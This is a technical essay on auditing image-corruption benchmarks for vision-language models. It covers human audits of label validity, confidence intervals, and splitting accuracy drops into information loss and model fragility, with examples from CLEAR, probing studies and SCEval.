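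Models often make the same errors, at least on text. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies judge pairs of written answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The most relevant evidence for DecisionRobust comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where language models grading text repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

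SCEval suggests that models share errors on damaged pictures too. It had 17 clean items that at least ten of its 14 models failed, and strong noise raised that number to 75. Under the most harmful visual damage, people got about 13% of the audited versions wrong, which would be about 35 of 273 items. Even if all 35 were among the 75, people could still answer roughly 40 of the items that most models failed. A filter that relied on models like these would discard many of the failures that best show the models' fragility.

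This kind of filter can also let unreadable images through, because two models that infer the same plausible answer from the context will both match the gold answer if it is the usual answer.

*CaptionQA* (2025) uses models to reduce human review, but only people can reject a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each question about a clean image, with extra options for marking the question ambiguous or unanswerable. If both choose the gold answer, the question enters the benchmark; otherwise, a person reviews it. This cut the number of questions people had to review by more than 90%. The reduction would be smaller on damaged images, where models disagree more often, and people should also check a sample of the accepted images for lucky guesses.

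### An audit with 200 items

A benchmark author could combine the best parts of these checks as follows, for one kind of corruption at three severities.

1. Draw 200 items at random, with a fixed number for each type of question, such as 50 each for reading, counting, colour and position. Fix the list before running any models.
2. Make four versions of each item, one clean and three corrupted. Divide the items into four blocks of 50 and recruit 20 annotators in four groups of five. Each group sees one block clean, one at each severity, and the groups rotate. Everyone sees every item once, and five people see each version.
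3. Give annotators the file that the models will receive, at the same size. Have them type an answer if possible, or decline and choose a reason, as VizWiz's crowd workers could.
4. Record how sure they are, then lock the reply.
5. After all 200 items, reveal the gold answers and ask whether each is defensible. Use these judgements to find bad labels and acceptable alternatives, and use the blind answers to decide what the image still shows.
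6. Count a label as preserved if at least four of the five people gave it. Use a separate group for any comparison between people and models.
7. Publish the result for every version, including those that failed, so that others can compare clean and corrupted scores on the same items.

The four-out-of-five rule guards against lucky guesses. If a picture has lost all its evidence and the question has four options, at least two of three guessing annotators will choose the gold answer 16% of the time, while at least four of five will do so only 1.6% of the time. Typed answers lower the risk further.

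Asking people how confident they are helps for the same reason. In an audit for *WOVEN* (2026), two people answered 250 questions blind and said whether they were sure, fairly sure or guessing on each one. They were right 96.9% of the time when they were sure and about 79% of the time otherwise. When several people give the correct answer but say they were guessing, their answers are weak evidence that the detail is visible.

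The design requires 4,000 replies. At the 47 seconds per reply used in the VizWiz estimate, they would take about 52 hours, or 2.6 hours per person.

Suppose people establish the original label for 184 of the 200 items at severity 3, or 92%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.92, n is 200 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%, so the corruption has probably made between 5% and 13% of the labels unrecoverable. We use the number of items for n, rather than the 1,000 replies, because five people looking at the same blurred sign tend to succeed or fail together.

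The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when nearly every item passes. If people establish all 200 labels, it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from 98.1% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. In simulations of up to 100 yes-or-no results for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson's 95% interval contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with only 84% for a standard t-interval.

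Two hundred items are enough for an overall figure but not for each type of question. If people establish 46 of the 50 reading labels, which is also 92%, the interval runs from 81% to 97%. An author who wants to know whether blur destroys print more often than it destroys colour should plan on 200 items of each type.

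## Separating information loss from model fragility

An audit like SCEval's shows which labels can no longer be determined from the corrupted images. A model may also fail on items that people can still answer, so the audit alone can't show how much of the model's score drop comes from lost information. Combining the audit with the model's scores gives an estimate of how much of the drop comes from items that people can still answer.

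### Processing can't add evidence

Information theory limits what any viewer can get from a damaged image. According to the data-processing inequality, if software computes z from x alone, then z can't carry more information about y than x does:

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let y be the closing time on the shop sign, x the clean photograph and z the blurred one. The blurred photograph carries at most as much information about the closing time as the clean one. A sharpened version of the blurred photograph carries at most as much as the blurred one, so sharpening can't bring back what the blur removed.

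Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing data cannot reduce the lowest achievable error rate for decisions between two classes. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) had already drawn the same conclusion for visual decisions.

Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* that if two different scenes produce the same image, no network, however large, can tell them apart without additional knowledge. Prior knowledge can still supply an answer. Suppose a blur makes 16:00 and 18:00 look identical, and 70% of the shops with one of these closing times close at 18:00. A viewer who always answers 18:00 is right 70% of the time, but wrong about every shop that closes at 16:00.

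The inequality also describes the best possible viewer, and real models fall well short of that. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of random data with thousands of measurements per example. For one of the class separations they test, with 2,000 measurements per example, the best possible classifier is wrong 6.7% of the time. By their formula, a simple classifier trained on 50 examples of each class is wrong about 32% of the time. A preprocessing step that discards half of the dimensions but keeps the direction separating the classes lowers this to about 26%. The step adds no information, but it makes the existing information easier to learn from. They found a similar benefit from removing noise from small photographs before classifying them.

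A model may do better on a processed image because the processing adds a good guess at the lost detail or because it makes the remaining evidence easier to use.

### The two parts of a drop

Call an item valid if a viewer can still establish its label from the corrupted image, and let v be the share of valid items. The model's overall accuracy is an average over valid and invalid items, weighted by their shares. Subtracting its corrupted accuracy from its clean accuracy gives

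drop = v × (clean − corrupted accuracy on valid items) + (1 − v) × (clean − corrupted accuracy on invalid items)

The first part measures fragility, and the second measures information loss. Suppose a model scores 80% on clean images overall and 84% on the clean versions of the 70% of items that stay valid. Its clean accuracy on the other 30% is then (80 − 0.7 × 84) / 0.3, or 70.7%.

| Items | Share | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Part of the drop |
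|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 70% | 84% | 76% | 5.6 points |
| Invalid | 30% | 70.7% | 25% | 13.7 points |
| All | 100% | 80% | 60.7% | 19.3 points |

Accuracy on the valid items falls by 8 points, from 84% to 76%. Comparing that 76% with the published 80%, which includes the invalid items, gives a loss of only 4 points. SCEval makes the same mismatched comparison in its main table.

The second part also depends on how the model behaves when the evidence is gone. If it declined to answer every invalid item, its accuracy on them would be zero, and the apparent information loss would rise from 13.7 points to 21.2. A model that guesses well would make the loss look smaller on the same images. Declining is the right response, so a benchmark should report refusals separately.

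Errors in v can greatly change the split between information loss and fragility. If people overlooked usable evidence in a third of the invalid items, and the model scored about the same on these as on the other invalid items, 4.6 points would move from information loss to fragility, nearly doubling fragility to 10.2 points.

Validity is also a matter of degree. People may still be able to read a faint sign but make more mistakes than they do with the clean version. SCEval accounts for this by subtracting people's performance loss on valid items from the model's.

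### Why rPC can't make the split

In the example, rPC is 60.7/80, or 76%. Very different situations produce the same figure.

| | Valid items | Accuracy on valid items | Accuracy on invalid items | Fragility | Information loss | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 70% | 84% → 76% | 70.7% → 25% | 5.6 | 13.7 | 76% |
| All the evidence survives | 100% | 80% → 60.7% | none | 19.3 | 0 | 76% |
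| The model uses all it can | 70% | 84% → 84% | 70.7% → 6.3% | 0 | 19.3 | 76% |

An engineer could try to recover all 19.3 points in the second row by improving the model, but in the third row only a better camera or better guesses would raise the score. Averaging over severities makes rPC even harder to interpret, because v may be close to 1 at severity 1 and much lower at severity 5.

Items that corruption hardly affects also bring rPC closer to 100%. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions questions that a model can answer without the picture, items that are visually simple, and items that don't depend on the detail that the corruption affects. These items also dilute the fragility part of the formula.

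### How much the tested models could have avoided

Few benchmarks publish all the numbers that the formula needs, but some of the results in earlier sections allow a rough estimate.

| Test | Clean and damaged scores | Comparison | Avoidable share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO-World, pixelated COCO | 37.5 → 5.3 | GLEE kept 88% of its clean score | Probably most |
| Faster R-CNN, thickest synthetic fog | 36.4 → 18.7 | Reached 26.2 after training with stylized images | At least 42% |
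| Document questions with Tesseract, 72 dpi | 82.5 → 24.4 | Reached 75.6 with a VLM as the reader | At least 88% |
| 58 models, real pages in PureDocBench | Drop of 11.6 | Removing unreadable pages raised scores by 2.3 | At most about 80% |
| 14 models, SCEval's most harmful visual damage | Drop of 11.4 | Lost 11.0 on the 92% of versions that stayed valid | About 89% |

The two minimum figures are valid only if the better system read the evidence and didn't just guess better. The PureDocBench figure is a maximum because annotators inspected only the pages most likely to be unreadable.

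Other cases allow even less precise estimates. ACDC has no clean version of each image, but its invalid-mask oracle suggests that wrong answers on unreadable pixels account for about a ninth of DeepLabv3+'s shortfall from a perfect score. VizWiz has no clean scores to compare with. For CHART NOISe and VLM-RobustBench, nobody has measured v.

These estimates suggest that models often fail when the image still contains the evidence they need, but the tests with usable comparisons aren't a random sample. None of them isolates tiny objects or exact counts, for which v is likely to be lowest.

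### Human performance as a pass mark

Asking people is the most direct way to estimate v. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used human performance to set requirements for vision software. About 2,000 people looked at each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. The researchers rated the visual change in each picture from 0 to 1 and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly. A model meets the requirement if its accuracy on pictures damaged up to that point is at least as high as on clean ones.

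A second requirement, which needs no labels, is that the model's answers must stay the same over the range of corruption in which people's answers stay the same. A model can meet one requirement and do badly on the other, because it may keep its overall accuracy while changing its answers to many individual images.

None of the 13 models met either requirement with 95% confidence, although the accuracy of those trained on ImageNet fell short by at most about half a percentage point. The range of brightness changes in ImageNet-C went beyond what people could tolerate, while its ranges of noise, defocus blur and frost did not reach that limit.

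Testing only within the human range keeps v close to 1, so almost any drop counts as fragility. This is a good way to set requirements, but the range applies only to the task people did. People tolerated defocus blur up to 0.98 on the scale because a car stays recognizable long after its number plate becomes unreadable. Hu and colleagues say each task, type of image and corruption needs its own human data. They also define their requirements for detection and segmentation, but tested them only on classification.

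People can also miss evidence that a machine can extract, such as a difference of one or two brightness levels. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, a follow-up with 7,718 participants and 16 object categories, measures separately how far a model falls short of people and how far it surpasses them. Suppose people score 95%, 80% and 40% at three increasing levels of damage, and a model scores 90%, 60% and 45%. People lead at the first two levels, by 8.3 points averaged over all three. Their average score is 71.7, so the model's human-relative index is 1 − 8.3/71.7, or 0.88. The model leads only at the worst level, by 1.7 points averaged over all three. Its average score is 65, so its superiority index is 1.7/65, or 0.03.

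Few of the real models surpassed people, and only by a small margin at certain levels of damage. The participants again had only a fifth of a second, which the researchers chose to make the comparison with networks fairer. An audit of what an image still shows should instead give people every advantage, including unlimited time and the ability to zoom in and change the brightness and contrast. By the data-processing inequality, these tools can't add evidence, though a network that redraws the picture may add detail from its training.

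### Training a model on the damage

Training a model on similar damage can reveal evidence that other models miss. Stylized training did this for detectors in fog, and training on distant frames raised Hawkeye's scores on small text.

When a specially trained model gives the right answer, either the image still contains usable evidence or the model has learned what to guess. Covering the relevant detail can show how much each contributes. Suppose the model reads 60% of blurred closing times correctly, but gets only 35% right when a grey patch hides the time. Then 25 percentage points depend on what remains in the hidden pixels, and the other 35 come from context or guessing.

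A model's failure on a corrupted image is weak evidence that the image lacks the detail the task needs, because more training data, a larger model or a different design might have found the answer. Treating the errors of Turgeman and Tirer's simple classifier as a measure of missing information would overestimate the loss almost fivefold.

### CLEAR restores the picture before answering

A third option is to repair the image first. In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Bagel, a model that can answer questions about pictures and generate them. CLEAR first assesses whether the damage prevents an answer. If so, the model generates an internal representation of a cleaner picture and uses it alongside the damaged one. Training starts with examples of this procedure and continues with rewards based mainly on correct answers.

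The researchers ran their tests on MMD-Bench, which applies 16 corruptions at three strengths to six existing benchmarks. They describe many fine details at the highest strength as "unrecoverable without additional information", but they keep the original answers and don't report checking whether people could still give those answers from the corrupted images.

| Model | Clean | Highest strength | Drop |
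|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 66.86 | 59.57 | 7.29 |
| CLEAR | 70.27 | 64.96 | 5.31 |

CLEAR scores 5.4 points higher than Bagel on damaged pictures, but it also scores 3.4 points higher on clean ones, so only the remaining 2 points are an improvement in robustness. Its lead is 7.2 points under motion blur, which leaves traces of the original detail spread over the image. Under graffiti, which paints over the detail, the lead is 3.6 points, almost the same as on clean pictures. One would expect this difference if much of the extra gain under blur came from detail that survived it.

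Hao and colleagues tested the restored representation by replacing it with a representation of the damaged picture, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The score fell from 64.96 to 62.06. They conclude that the model recovers visual structure "absent from the degraded input". If they mean new evidence about the scene, this can't be right, because the model generates the restored representation from the damaged picture, the question and what it learned in training. The restoration may have made faint evidence easier to use or added plausible detail. Some of the fall may also have come from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

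In one example, compression has destroyed the logo on an HP laptop. CLEAR restores the image, narrows the brand to Dell or HP, and answers "Dell". If the laptop had been a Dell, the benchmark would have counted this guess as a success of restoration. *Rethinking Generative Methods for Image Restoration in Physics-based Vision* (2022) likewise treats a network's learned parameters as a separate source of the content in a restored image.

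Qiu suggests ways to check whether a restored detail comes from the image or was made up by the model. One is to restore the same picture several times with different random starting points. If half of the restored signs read 16:00 and half read 18:00, the blurred digit doesn't determine the answer. If all of them read 18:00, the model may still be biased toward that time, so the test should include signs that really read 16:00. Another check is to blur the restored picture again and compare it with the original blurred one. A mismatch reveals a bad restoration, but a match is only weak evidence of a good one because both closing times may look the same when blurred.

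### When the tested model sets the standard

Some studies use the tested model's behaviour to decide whether image damage has removed the evidence. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs factual questions about things in pictures, such as which country a palace is in. A wrong answer could mean that the model didn't recognize the palace or didn't know the fact.

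They first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct palace, then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. A model that got all four answers right counted as recognizing the palace. They then damaged the picture step by step with blur, noise, compression and shrinking. The first version in which the model no longer recognized the palace became an example of "visual-evidence failure".

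This method suits their purpose of predicting what kind of help a model needs. If a model recognizes the palace only in a clear picture, repairing the picture may help. But the method is circular as a measure of information loss, because it counts every failure of recognition as missing evidence. Suppose people can name the building in 100 damaged pictures, and one model fails on 30 of them while another fails on 5. The method would classify 30 pictures as lacking evidence for the first model and 5 for the second, although both models were given the same pictures. It therefore can't detect this kind of fragility. Vo and colleagues warn that their categories are specific to each model and don't establish the cause of an error.

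Their control for prior knowledge is useful, though. They replaced each picture with a blank white one and removed the question if any of the four models could still answer it correctly. Corruption benchmarks could apply the same filter before corrupting the images.

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) measured how closely face detectors' output on corrupted photographs matched their output on the clean originals. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs from four datasets, producing about 5 million images, and ran six detectors on them. Because the datasets had no suitable face boxes, they treated each detector's boxes on the clean photograph as correct and calculated AP against those. They argue that this separates the effect of the noise from the detector's initial performance.

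Agreement measures how much the output changes between the clean and noisy versions of a photograph, and it needs no labels. But it doesn't penalize a detector for missing a face in both versions, and it does penalize one that mistakes a clock for a face in the clean version and corrects the error in the noisy one. It also penalizes a detector that stops reporting a face because the damage has erased it. The second requirement from Hu and colleagues handles this last problem better, because it calls for agreement only within the range where people's own answers stay the same.

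### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model received the evidence but didn't use it in its answer. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read an answer from a model's internal activations. They placed probes after the vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers; after the layer that passes these numbers to the language model; and at the language model's output. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the probes weren't learning the task by themselves.

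On synthetic images of one to four objects, a probe on the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 gave the right count 93% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 81% of the time. The right count could therefore be recovered from the encoder in many of the cases the model got wrong.

They also added noise, blur and snow to PASCAL VOC pictures. The table shows how often the encoder probe and the model's answer identified the main object, before and after corruption.

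| Model | Encoder probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 38.0% → 38.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 94.1% → 87.3% |

BLIP-2's answers were mostly wrong with or without corruption, even though its encoder kept enough evidence to identify the object in 95% of the corrupted pictures. Its rPC was still just over 100%, which would make it the most robust of the three models by that measure.

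If a probe can recover the answer from the model's activations, that is good evidence that the image still contains it, provided that the answer can't be predicted from context alone. A failed probe is much harder to interpret, because corruption may change the activations in ways not covered by the probe's training, even if the evidence is still there. Training the probe on corrupted images as well would reduce this risk.

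The spatial tests show how a probe can miss evidence. The larger LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 74% of questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, but the encoder probe managed only 50.5%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, and a language model without any picture scored 25.6%, about chance. Most of the information the probe missed must therefore have been in the encoder's output, although Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for losing spatial information. The probe may have missed it because it used an average over all parts of the picture, which can blur the differences between positions.

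In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced the damage by copying parts of a clean picture's internal representation into a model that was processing a blurred, noisy or dark version. In four models, copying 12 to 23 well-chosen image tokens, each representing part of the picture, had half the effect of copying them all. After a certain layer, copying no longer repaired the answer. This method can't show what the damaged picture retains, because the repair uses information from the clean one. But it could help locate the task-relevant detail, and auditors could then ask people about that part of the picture.

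### Boxes, masks, text and counts

The best way to estimate v depends on the label.

| Label | How to find what is still valid | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Several people draw boxes on the corrupted image without seeing the original | Detection of the same valid objects in both versions |
| Mask | Several people name the class at sampled pixels | Accuracy or IoU on the same valid pixels |
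| Text | Several people transcribe it and leave gaps | Accuracy on the same legible characters |
| Count | Several people give a number and a range | Exact accuracy where they agree on the original count, otherwise ranges |

For boxes, a detector trained on similar damage can suggest objects that people may have overlooked, which they can then check at higher contrast. The two-part formula works for recall at a fixed confidence and IoU, because recall is an average over objects. It doesn't work exactly for AP, which depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes. A benchmark can instead calculate the drop in AP from clean to corrupted images twice, once with every label and once with invalid objects treated as ignore regions in both sets of images. The second drop reflects fragility, and the difference between the two drops roughly estimates the information loss.

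Annotators can judge a sample of pixels, because drawing new masks would take too long. Twenty pixels from each of Cityscapes' 500 validation images would give 10,000 judgements for one corruption at one severity. At ten seconds each, these would take one annotator about 28 hours, whereas labelling all 500 images at ACDC's rate would take 1,650 hours. The sample should include enough pixels from small classes such as poles and pedestrians, since an even sample would consist mostly of road and buildings.

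Text is the best case for comparing machine readers because a benchmark can use random codes or invented numbers that nobody could guess. Comparing different types of reader on these strings may reveal legible characters that people missed. For ordinary words, human transcripts are a safer guide to what is legible.

Probes are most useful for counts, where a model's answer often fails to reflect what its encoder has captured. Probe results should be compared with human answers, because a probe can also learn which counts are common.

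### The numbers to report

A benchmark can give readers what they need to make the split with a short list of numbers for each corruption and severity:

1. The share of items that stay valid, with a confidence interval and the rule for deciding.
2. Clean and corrupted accuracy on the valid items.
3. Clean and corrupted accuracy on the invalid items.
4. The share of refusals in each of these groups.
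5. Accuracy without the image, on the same items.

The first three entries contain the five numbers in the formula. If a separate group of people also answers both versions of the valid items, their loss measures how much harder the corruption makes the task. When the benchmark mixes reading, counting and colour questions, it should report each type separately.

The fragility estimate can be very uncertain. Suppose an audit finds 140 valid items out of 200, and the model changes from right to wrong on 15 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its accuracy has fallen by 11/140, or 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14. The audit would need about 800 items to halve the width of that interval.
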